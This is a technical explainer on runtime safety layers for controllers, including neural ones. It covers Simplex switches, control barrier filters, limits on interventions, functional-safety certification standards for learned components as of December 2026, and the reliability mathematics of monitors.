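A switch intervenes abruptly. In the car, the driver has full control until the switch triggers, and then the brakes come on at full force. A filter responds more gradually, because it changes the command only as much as safety requires.

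The mathematics goes back to the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that, under some smoothness conditions, a set of states with $h \ge 0$ is invariant exactly when $h$ never decreases on the boundary. This is hard to use directly, because a rule that applies only on the boundary gives no warning before the process gets there. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey a version that applies throughout the safe set. The function $h$ is a *control barrier function* if, in every state, at least one permitted command $u$ satisfies

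$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it runs out, and must not shrink at all when it reaches zero.

At each step, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the one the main controller requested:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

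The set $U$ contains the commands that the actuators can carry out. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does for the car, the optimization problem is a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly and reliably.

In the car, the command is the acceleration $a$, and the margin changes at the rate $-v(1 + a/b)$. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, the filter must keep

$$a \le b\left(\frac{0.5\,h}{v} - 1\right)$$

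Suppose the driver asks for 3 m/s² while travelling at 20 m/s, and ignore the delay. At 100 metres from the wall the filter reduces the acceleration to 2.5 m/s², and at 80 metres it allows none. At 60 metres it brakes at 2.5 m/s², and at 40 metres it brakes fully. A Simplex switch would have done nothing until about 40 metres. The designers choose the function $\alpha$, and a steeper one would make the filter brake later and more sharply. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both approaches on a similar car, the filters were slightly more cautious than the switches.

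Ames and colleagues report that any sufficiently smooth controller satisfying the barrier condition keeps the process in the safe set. If noise pushes the state slightly outside, the condition requires $h$ to rise, which brings the process back. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that a process that outside forces keep disturbing stays within a relaxed version of the safe set, but not necessarily within the original. The car's designers would therefore have to draw the boundary some way in front of the wall.

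Finding a suitable $h$ is usually the hard part. If the car's designers had used only the distance, $h = d$, the margin would change at the rate $-v$, which does not include acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. The filter must also have a command that satisfies the condition in every safe state. The car always has one, full braking, but a process with several limits and weak actuators may reach a state where no command satisfies all the limits. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for that case, so a filter doesn't entirely remove the need for a switch.

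Designers can also combine the two approaches. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a barrier function to derive a quick test for when to switch controllers. In simulations of a microgrid, a small local electricity network, the system switched from a neural controller to its backup only shortly before a safety violation would have become unavoidable. The simulated microgrid stayed safe even when attackers tampered with the neural controller's inputs.

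### Doing without a verified backup

Simplex needs a recovery function verified in advance. According to *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), there is no direct way to construct one if the process or its limits are nonlinear. The paper's design instead verifies each recovery plan while the system is running, so the program that produces the plans can be unreliable.

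At each step, the main controller outputs a command. The backup controller builds a plan that begins with this command and then takes the process somewhere it can stay safe indefinitely. A checker simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the checker discards it and continues with the last plan that passed. A safe plan is always stored, because only another safe plan can replace it. The proof is again by induction and holds even if both controllers are wrong, but it requires a correct checker, an accurate model, and a safe plan to start with.

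Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones, which the researchers had extended to handle more than two aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. Adding the checker, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept the aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the checker interfered much less with the routes. The minimum separation was 1,600 feet with the checker and 5,342 feet with the networks alone. Fifteen aircraft crossed in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

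The closest approach among those fifteen was 1,500.5 feet, half a foot above the limit. That is a good result in a simulation where the checker has an exact model, but a real aircraft would need a margin for wind and sensor error. Mehmood and colleagues tested such errors with seven simulated robots, where calculating the range of possible positions took about two milliseconds. The aircraft needed more computation. A laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, so simulating fifteen in turn would cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. For a longer plan, the checker would need faster hardware or it would keep falling back on its stored plan.

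### Retraining the main controller

If a safety layer keeps overriding the same mistake, the system stays safe but does not complete its task. Phan and colleagues add a module that retrains a neural main controller while the recovery function is in control. The network continues to compute commands, and the module simulates them one step ahead. If a command would have taken the system out of the safe set, the network receives a large penalty.

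The simulated rover started from 10,000 random points. The layer took over in 456 of these runs, which provided about 71,000 training updates. In later tests without the layer, from 1,000 starting points, the number of runs in which the network would have triggered a takeover fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar ground.

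In a separate experiment with a balancing pendulum, Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a network with a safety layer. The first replaced each unsafe command with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement. The resulting networks issued an unsafe command in all 1,000 test runs. The second penalised the network for its own unsafe command, and the resulting networks issued none. If a layer corrects a network's mistakes without signalling them, the network may not learn to avoid them and may come to depend on the layer.

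Retraining improves performance but does not strengthen the guarantee, which still comes from a recovery function certified in advance. Phan and colleagues also assume that both controllers can observe the full state. This is a strong assumption for their second example, an artificial pancreas that delivers insulin to people with diabetes, because much of the relevant state is inside the patient's body.

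### Letting the two sides cooperate

Safety standards generally forbid a safety layer from relying on information from the component it monitors. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this rule for self-driving cars. An earlier design from the same research group stopped the car whenever its driving software missed a nearby obstacle, even one in another lane.

The design adds a link in each direction between the safety layer and the driving software. When the layer finds a command unsafe, it first sends the software the constraint the command breaks, such as an obstacle's position, and asks for a new command. It applies the brakes only if the new command also fails the check. The safety guarantee still holds because the layer checks every command before it takes effect.

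The link from the driving software to the safety layer is riskier. Bansal and colleagues prove that the layer may use an output of the driving software if that output neither feeds into nor depends on the function the layer checks. Their layer checks obstacle detection, so it may use lane detection to judge whether an obstacle is in the car's path. However, it may not use an earlier processing stage that feeds obstacle detection, because one fault there could cause errors in both obstacle detection and the safety layer.

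Bansal and colleagues tested this link in a driving simulator with faults that made the software fail to detect a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the software alone crashed in all ten runs, while both safety designs stopped in time. With the obstacle in the next lane, the earlier design completed the route in one run out of ten, and the new design in seven. The driving software in these tests could not accept constraints, so they tested the link in the other direction separately, in another simulator, where the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. No experiment has yet used both links together.

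The design performs better, but it assumes that sensors work, obstacles stand still and lane detection is correct. As Bansal and colleagues argue, a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, but the new link gives the fault another way to cause harm. They calculate that if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, the risk can be higher than in the earlier design, though never higher than with no safety layer. Their definition of independence also lets both functions use the same camera, so a common-cause failure could disable both.

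### Limits on the intervention itself

Limits can apply to the safety layer's interventions as well as to the process. They matter most for a tuning layer, because a tuning layer's changes stay in force. Interventions can be bounded in four ways (step size, range, frequency and total effect), which give very different protection.

A limit on step size looks reassuring because each change is small. But if a layer may change a setting $u$ by at most $\delta$ each time, the most that anyone can prove after $n$ changes is

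$$|u_n - u_0| \le n\delta$$

The bound grows with every step, and the effect on the process can grow even faster if it accumulates. In Phan and colleagues' artificial pancreas, for example, no command can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it, so the strongest recovery available is to turn the pump off.

A hypothetical pump starts at 1 mg of a drug per hour, and its program may raise the flow by at most 1 mg per hour at each adjustment. The invented figures below show the worst case over the first 24 hours as the designers add limits one at a time.

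| Limits in force | Highest flow | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Step size only, with a change every minute | 1,440 mg/h | 17,292 mg |
| Also at most one change an hour | 24 mg/h | 300 mg |
| Also a flow of at most 5 mg/h | 5 mg/h | 110 mg |
| Also at most 30 mg in any 24 hours | 5 mg/h | 30 mg |

The frequency limit slows the increase but doesn't stop it. The range limit stops the flow from rising past a maximum, but the pump can stay at that maximum indefinitely, so only the limit on the total caps the dose. Designers of real systems have overlooked this distinction, and repeated small interventions contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

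Barrier filters need the same scrutiny. At each moment they make the smallest change that meets the safety constraint, but the optimisation doesn't track how long they have been intervening. Hobbs and colleagues suggest recording how often a layer intervenes and how large its changes are, which would at least reveal when a filter had become the main controller.

The limits also have different requirements. A range limit needs only the current value, a frequency limit needs a reliable clock, and a limit on the total needs a record of past interventions that survives a restart. Without that record, every restart would reset the allowance. Even with it, capping the total dose limits the harm only if the designers know how quickly the drug leaves the body, which again requires a correct model.

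Limits can also prevent a necessary intervention, because a layer that has used up its allowance on false alarms cannot respond to a real danger later. The designers must decide in advance what the layer should do once its allowance runs out. For the pump, it could shut off the flow and call a nurse, but there may be no equivalent for an aircraft in flight.

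## What do certification standards require of a safety layer?

The Simplex and barrier-filter proofs hold only if the model, measurements and timing are right. A certificate records that an assessor has examined the evidence for premises like these and accepted it for a stated use. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes certification as a judgement that the risks of using a particular system in a particular setting are acceptable.

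### What a certificate covers

A certificate for safety equipment specifies a function, a hazard, a level of rigour and the conditions of use. For a chemical vessel, it might state that the trip system closes the feed valve within two seconds when the pressure passes 10 bar, to prevent the vessel from bursting. It might rate this function at safety integrity level 2 in a plant that handles certain chemicals and tests the valve every year. The certificate would not cover a leaking pipe, or the same equipment in a plant where pressure rises faster.

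IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, uses the same definition. Nobody could certify a safety layer described only as making the plant safer, because that description doesn't include a specific hazardous event.

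To guarantee the function, a monitor must also be able to detect when the requirement has been broken. Rushby explains that a monitor can enforce a rule that something bad never happens, but not a rule that something good eventually happens, because it might always still happen. Adding a deadline makes the second kind of rule enforceable. On the A340 that ran short of fuel, no monitor could have enforced a requirement that the pumps eventually move fuel, but one could have checked that they ran at least once an hour.

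Rushby writes the ideal form of a certificate as a theorem:

$$A_1, \ldots, A_n,\ S \vdash R$$

This means that the design $S$ provably meets the requirement $R$ as long as the assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$ hold. For the car in the last section, one assumption is that the brakes can decelerate it at 5 m/s². Once the assumptions are written out, a monitor can check some of them during operation. A broken assumption isn't always dangerous, since weak brakes matter little in a parked car. Designers therefore still have to decide whether the monitor should log the problem or act on it.

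### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of failure probabilities.

| Level | On demand: average chance of failing when needed | Continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
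| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The on-demand column is for a layer that has to act at most once a year, such as a pressure trip. The continuous column is for one that acts more often, such as a barrier filter that processes every command. The two columns correspond because a year has nearly 10,000 hours. If a trip faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in 100, it lets the hazard through about once a century, or roughly $10^{-6}$ times an hour.

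The required level depends on how much risk the layer must remove. Suppose the vessel would pass its pressure limit once in ten years, and the plant's owners and regulator will accept a burst once in 5,000 years. The trip may then fail on at most one demand in 500, which falls within SIL 2.

The figure of once in ten years depends on the main controller. IEC 61508 allows an untrusted controller beneath a safety layer, but unless engineers develop that controller as safety equipment too, they may not claim that it has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years).

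### Duplicating a channel

Three quantities determine how much a second channel helps. *Hardware fault tolerance* is the number of faults a system can have and still perform its safety function. Two channels have a tolerance of one if either can trip the plant alone, but zero if both must agree. *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that automatic self-tests detect. The *common-cause factor*, $\beta$, is the share of a channel's failures that disable the other channel too.

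Suppose one channel, made up of a sensor, some logic and a valve, has five dangerous failures per million hours. A failure is dangerous here if it leaves the channel unable to trip. Self-tests find 80 percent of these failures, and the plant then shuts down until someone repairs the channel. The rest, $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ per hour, stay hidden until the annual test, so $T = 8{,}760$ hours. At a time $t$ after a test, the chance that the channel has a hidden failure is about $\lambda t$. The average over the year is

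$$P_1 \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2} = 4.4 \times 10^{-3}$$

For two channels, either of which can trip the plant, the average is

$$P_2 \approx \frac{\big((1-\beta)\lambda T\big)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta \lambda T}{2}$$

The left-hand term covers separate failures in both channels, and the right-hand term covers shared failures. The divisor is 3, rather than the 4 that squaring $\lambda T/2$ would give, because the chance of a hidden failure peaks in both channels at the same time, just before the annual test.

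| Arrangement | Chance of failing on demand | Band |
|---|---|---|
| One channel without self-tests | $2.2 \times 10^{-2}$ | SIL 1 |
| One channel with self-tests | $4.4 \times 10^{-3}$ | SIL 2 |
| Two channels, no shared failures | $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | SIL 4 |
| Two channels, $\beta$ = 5% | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | SIL 3 |
| Three channels, $\beta$ = 5% | $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | SIL 3 |

With a common-cause factor $\beta$ of 5 percent, shared failures account for nine-tenths of the result, and adding a third channel makes almost no difference. The money would be better spent on a different make of sensor or a separate cable route. Engineers usually choose $\beta$ from a scored checklist in the standard, which covers separation, diversity and similar measures, so the number that most affects the result is largely a judgement.

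IEC 61508 also caps the level that a design can claim, regardless of the calculated result. The cap depends on the fault tolerance and on the share of all failures that are harmless or detected. If half of this channel's failures are harmless, that share is 90 percent. For a complex device such as a microprocessor, the cap is then SIL 2 with one channel and SIL 3 with two, so the design could not claim the SIL 4 result in the table even if $\beta$ were zero.

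### Splitting a requirement between two components

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses a related scale. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The grade below A is QM (quality management), which means ordinary good engineering is enough.

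The standard lets engineers split a requirement between two components and develop one or both at a lower level, which is called *decomposition*. A level D requirement can become two at B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels of the two parts add up to the original level.

The split into D and QM suits a safety layer. In Koopman's electronic throttle, for example, engineers could develop the monitoring chip at D and the chip that calculates the throttle angle at QM. The main controller then needs no special assurance for that requirement, so it could even be a neural network.

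Each component must be able to meet the requirement by itself, and the two must be independent. Without independence, splitting the requirement between them only lowers the rigour of both. Independence is stricter than freedom from interference because it also rules out a single cause that disables both components. Suppose each component fails in one dangerous situation in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together in one situation in a million. If a tenth of each component's failures come from a shared cause, both fail together in about one in 10,000, or 100 times as often.

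Adding levels is a convention that nobody has derived for software. In experiments that Littlewood and Rushby reviewed, separately written programs failed on the same inputs, which suggests that two components at B may provide less assurance than one at D. The split into D and QM is easier to defend because the monitor alone must meet level D. Engineers still have to show that the QM component cannot disable the monitor.

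### Partitions in avionics

Running programs on separate chips makes it easier to argue that they are independent, but it adds weight, wiring and cost. Many airliners therefore run programs of different criticality on shared computers, where an operating system keeps the programs apart by *partitioning* memory and time.

Partitioning in space gives each program its own region of memory. A circuit in the processor checks every access and blocks any outside the program's region. Partitioning in time gives each program fixed windows in a repeating schedule. If a program overruns its window, the operating system suspends it and starts the next program.

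Time partitioning protects a monitor from a runaway program but delays its response. If the monitor reads its sensors once per 100-millisecond cycle, a danger that arises just after one reading goes unnoticed until the next. Designers must add those 100 milliseconds to the worst-case delay, which for the car at 20 m/s moves the trigger at least two metres further from the wall.

A fault in the partitioning software could affect every program on the computer. DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, therefore requires that software to meet at least the level of the most critical program it separates. Engineers usually verify the partitioning by analysis and testing. They write programs designed to break out of their partitions, for example by writing to another program's memory or looping forever, and check that each attempt fails, though this covers only the attempts that someone thought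 of.

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the C code of the seL4 kernel behaves exactly as its specification describes. A *kernel* is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, and seL4 has only about 9,000 lines of code. Later proofs showed that a program running on seL4 can change only the memory it has permission to change, and that information cannot leak between partitions through memory. These proofs cover every possible sequence of requests to the kernel.

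The seL4 proofs assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes, that some start-up code is correct, and that the system's designers have given each program the right permissions. A memory fault that flips a bit violates the first assumption. The information-flow proof also does not cover leaks through timing.

Separation in time is harder to prove than separation in space. Researchers have calculated upper limits on how long seL4's operations take, but those limits depend on a timing model of one processor. When cores share a cache and a memory connection, a program on one core can slow down a program on another without overrunning its own time window. Avionics engineers mostly measure this slowdown and add a margin for it.

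### Design faults have no failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a chip fails at random by observing many identical chips, but this does not work for a design mistake, which causes a failure in every copy whenever the triggering conditions arise. IEC 61508 calls such failures *systematic failures*. The duplicated channel in the worked example gives no protection against them if both channels run the same program, since $\beta$ for a programming mistake is then effectively 100 percent.

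Testing can put a limit on the chance of such a failure, but only for modest targets. To show with 99 percent confidence that a function fails on no more than a fraction $p$ of demands, engineers need $n$ realistic tests without a failure, where

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.01$$

For $p = 10^{-3}$, this takes about 4,600 tests. The 1,670 automatic fly-ups that Shapiro reports for Auto GCAS would support a failure chance below about one in 360, which is in the SIL 2 band, if the test dives resembled real emergencies and nobody changed the software during testing. A continuous function with a target of $10^{-8}$ failures per hour would need 460 million hours of testing, or more than 50,000 years.

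The standards therefore prescribe how engineers must work. IEC 61508 recommends techniques for each level and grades the result as a *systematic capability* from 1 to 4. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and 26 for level D, whose failure would be minor. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A rule that triggers when an aircraft is both low and descending needs three tests to show this.

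Rushby considers these methods very effective at producing software that meets its requirements, but the requirements themselves may be unsafe. He describes an incident near Perth, Australia, in August 2005, when a Boeing 777's motion-sensing unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart program allowed for at most one, so the unit sent essentially random data to the autopilot, and the aircraft made a series of wild movements.

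Rushby also objects that the standards do not explain how the evidence they require shows that a system is safe. The tests of individual conditions, for example, might be meant to show that the testing was thorough, that the requirements were good, or that the program has no unintended functions. He prefers an *assurance case*, in which developers set out their claims, evidence and argument for an assessor to examine. Britain adopted this approach after several petrochemical disasters. He accepts that prescribed methods work well where technology changes slowly and experience has shown that they are effective.

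Much of the evidence that certification standards prescribe is meaningless for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent structural coverage. Engineers also can't trace an individual weight to a requirement, as they can a line of code. New standards therefore add rules for the data and the training.

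### Learned components in December 2026

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force. From SIL 2 upwards, it advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults and against software that reconfigures itself while running. A tuning layer built around a learned model would come close to doing both. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. The new edition clarifies how AI falls within its scope, but Part 1 sets AI-related requirements only for the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance. Part 2 adds requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures, according to IEC.

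ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, has the most detailed scheme, but as a technical report it offers guidance and sets no requirements. The edition from the Bureau of Indian Standards sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. Nobody yet knows of adequate methods for Class III. Deep neural networks are more likely to belong to Class II or III.

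The report's guidance also depends on what the technology does. A learned component may make decisions or run diagnostics inside a safety function if it belongs to Class I or II and has finished learning before use. A monitor can use AI if its designers justify its independence from the main controller. For the backup function, the report describes only conventional techniques.

A learned main controller beneath a safety layer can face fewer restrictions than a component inside the layer, depending on how it affects the layer. If segregation and control of its behaviour prevent it from affecting the safety function, it can belong to any class and keep learning while in use. If it changes how often the layer has to act, the report counts this as an indirect effect and applies the same limits on class and learning as for a component inside the layer. A Simplex design could probably qualify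 for the less restricted category, since its proof already assumes worst-case behaviour from the main controller. A plant that relies on an estimate of one demand on the layer in ten years could not, because the main controller's behaviour affects that rate.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists its scope as AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that oversee an AI system, and AI as a development tool. The part containing examples was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

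For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. It covers AI elements that themselves carry safety requirements, so a safety layer may contain a learned component if the manufacturer can make the safety argument.

Aviation is stricter. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are drafting a joint standard, ARP6983, which European documents call ED-324. According to slides on a 2025 draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Engineers cannot apply it above level C, the middle of aviation's five levels. The draft keeps the division between random and design faults. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, and its hardware as something that fails at random. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026,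 but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set a similar limit in its 2024 guidance. It will initially accept no machine-learning component that contains level A or B items, and it does not allow levels to be reduced inside such a component. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover AI that assists people and AI that cooperates with them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA (2026) opened a further draft of guidance for comment until 12 August, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and operations with no human present.

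| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Learned component inside the safety layer | Learned component beneath it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, third edition | Voting closed, unpublished | No detailed requirements in Part 1 | Yes, with little credit for reliability |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published guidance | Yes for Classes I and II, with learning finished | Yes; any class if it cannot affect the safety function |
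| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | Within its scope | Within its scope |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Yes, with a safety argument | Yes |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Up to level C, with learning finished | Up to level C for the component itself |
| EASA guidance | 2024 issue published, next issue in draft | Not at levels A or B | Not at levels A or B for the component itself |

ASTM F3269 offers another route for aircraft, since it places the learned function beneath an assured layer and concentrates the evidence on the layer.

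In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with a less critical function. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes, which the pilot can accept or reject. The FAA approved a method for showing that the network complies with the rules at level D.

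## How much safer does a monitor make the whole system?

Certification standards set targets for the parts of a safety layer, but whoever has to accept the risk also needs to know how often the main controller will break a limit without the monitor catching it. As with the two components of a split safety requirement, multiplying the main controller's failure rate by the chance that the monitor misses a failure is valid only if the failures are unrelated. Here, that means the situations in which the main controller fails are no harder than average for the monitor. Experiments with complex programs have contradicted this assumption.

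### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known experiment concerned *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter picks the majority answer. Advocates of this method calculated its reliability by assuming that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

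Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a common set would have filtered the same mistakes out of all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of an older program that had been through several million tests.

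Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the cases, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. They actually did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some pairs were much worse than the average suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Multiplying their failure rates predicts 0.3 shared failures. Although the Irvine program was right more than 99.9 percent of the time, it would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program.

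Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle they make, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were among the 231. Knight and Leveson put this down to a weak grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear on the point.

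Their evidence comes from short programs, at most 1,004 lines long, that all addressed the same problem. Most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the shared mistakes. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reports that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result. N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions cheap, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes, but the lower price doesn't make the versions less likely to share mistakes.

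### Why hard inputs defeat separate programs together

Statisticians worked out the mathematics of hard inputs in the 1980s, as Littlewood and Rushby recount. Let $\theta(x)$ be the *difficulty* of input $x$, the chance that a program written by a randomly chosen team fails on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is $\theta(x)^2$. Across all the inputs the system meets, the chance that both fail is the average of $\theta(x)^2$, which is larger than the square of the average $\theta(x)$ unless every input is equally hard.

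Suppose 99 percent of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and each program has a 10 percent chance of failing on any of the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000 overall. Both fail on

$$0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 10^{-4}$$

of inputs, which is 100 times the one in a million that multiplication predicts. Once the first program has failed, the input must be a hard one, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent.

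If the two programs come from different kinds of process, with difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and average failure probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the general formula is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\, p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance measures how much the same inputs tend to be hard for both processes. It could be negative if the inputs that are hard for one process are easy for the other, which is what designers hope for when they insist on different methods. But they need its value to calculate how much safer the monitor makes the system, and they usually can't estimate it.

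### A monitor that may have no faults at all

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by estimating the probability that the monitor has any fault that could ever make it fail, rather than how often it fails. They call a monitor *perfect* if it would never fail in operation, however long it ran. Perfection is plausible only for a very simple monitor, and even a simple one may not be perfect, so they call the monitor "possibly perfect" and work with its probability of imperfection.

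The derivation has three steps:

1. A missed failure occurs when the main controller breaks a safety limit and the monitor does not detect it.
2. A perfect monitor would have detected it. A missed failure can therefore happen only if the main controller fails *and* the monitor is imperfect.
3. Imperfection is a property of the monitor as a whole and is the same for every input. Knowing that the monitor is imperfect gives no information about whether the main controller will fail in the next hour, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

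Step 3 would be wrong for two failure rates, because a failure of one program suggests that the current input is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too. But a hard input cannot introduce a fault into a fault-free monitor. The result is simple but pessimistic, because it treats an imperfect monitor as if it missed every failure.

The multiplication assumes that both probabilities are known. An assessor has only beliefs about them, and those may be connected. Someone who sees the main controller fail in testing may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so lose confidence in the monitor too. Littlewood and Rushby argue that such a connection is reasonable only if the two parts have something in common. They therefore remove whatever is shared from the multiplication and count it separately. The bound on the rate of missed failures (Type 1) becomes

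$$\text{missed-failure rate} \le M_1 + F_A \times P_{B1}$$

The monitor can also act when it shouldn't. A similar argument gives the bound for false interventions (Type 2):

$$\text{false-intervention rate} \le M_2 + F_{B2} \times P_{B2}$$

The risk per hour is the sum of the two rates, each weighted by its cost:

$$\text{risk} \le c_1\,(M_1 + F_A P_{B1}) + c_2\,(M_2 + F_{B2} P_{B2})$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
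|---|---|
| $M_1$ | Missed failures per hour caused by anything the main controller and monitor share, such as a sensor |
| $F_A$ | Rate at which the main controller breaks a safety limit, leaving out the cases in $M_1$ |
| $P_{B1}$ | Probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure |
| $M_2$ | False interventions per hour caused by shared mechanisms |
| $F_{B2}$ | False interventions per hour if the monitor has a fault that can cause them |
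| $P_{B2}$ | Probability that the monitor has such a fault |
| $c_1$, $c_2$ | Cost of one missed failure and of one false intervention |

Perfection here means only that the monitor correctly checks the property its designers chose, even if they chose a poor one. Littlewood and Rushby exclude the risk of a poor choice from $P_{B1}$ because how well a property indicates danger varies between situations. The designers have to justify their choice separately.

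### The shared part dominates

Suppose the main controller breaks a limit once in 100,000 hours ($F_A = 10^{-5}$), the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect ($P_{B1} = 10^{-3}$), and shared mechanisms cause a missed failure once in ten million hours ($M_1 = 10^{-7}$). The bound is

$$10^{-7} + 10^{-5} \times 10^{-3} = 1.1 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

or about one missed failure in nine million hours. Without the monitor, the rate would be $1.01 \times 10^{-5}$, so adding it makes the system about 90 times safer. Further improvements to the monitor achieve very little:

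| Change to the design | Missed failures per hour, at most |
|---|---|
| None | $1.10 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Monitor ten times less likely to be imperfect | $1.01 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Monitor certainly perfect | $1.00 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Main controller fails ten times less often | $1.01 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Main controller fails ten times more often | $2.00 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Shared mechanisms fail ten times less often | $0.20 \times 10^{-7}$ |

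Shared mechanisms account for ten-elevenths of missed failures, so money is better spent on a separate sensor than on the monitor's program, as with the duplicated trip channels. The table also shows that, once a good monitor is in place, the rate of missed failures less than doubles when the main controller fails ten times as often.

The product $F_A \times P_{B1}$ is an average over two very different outcomes. With these numbers, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the monitor misses nothing and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it misses up to all of the main controller's failures. If thousands of aircraft carry the same monitor, either all of them have the fault or none do. This differs from a monitor that fails in one dangerous situation in 1,000, whose weakness would at least show up gradually.

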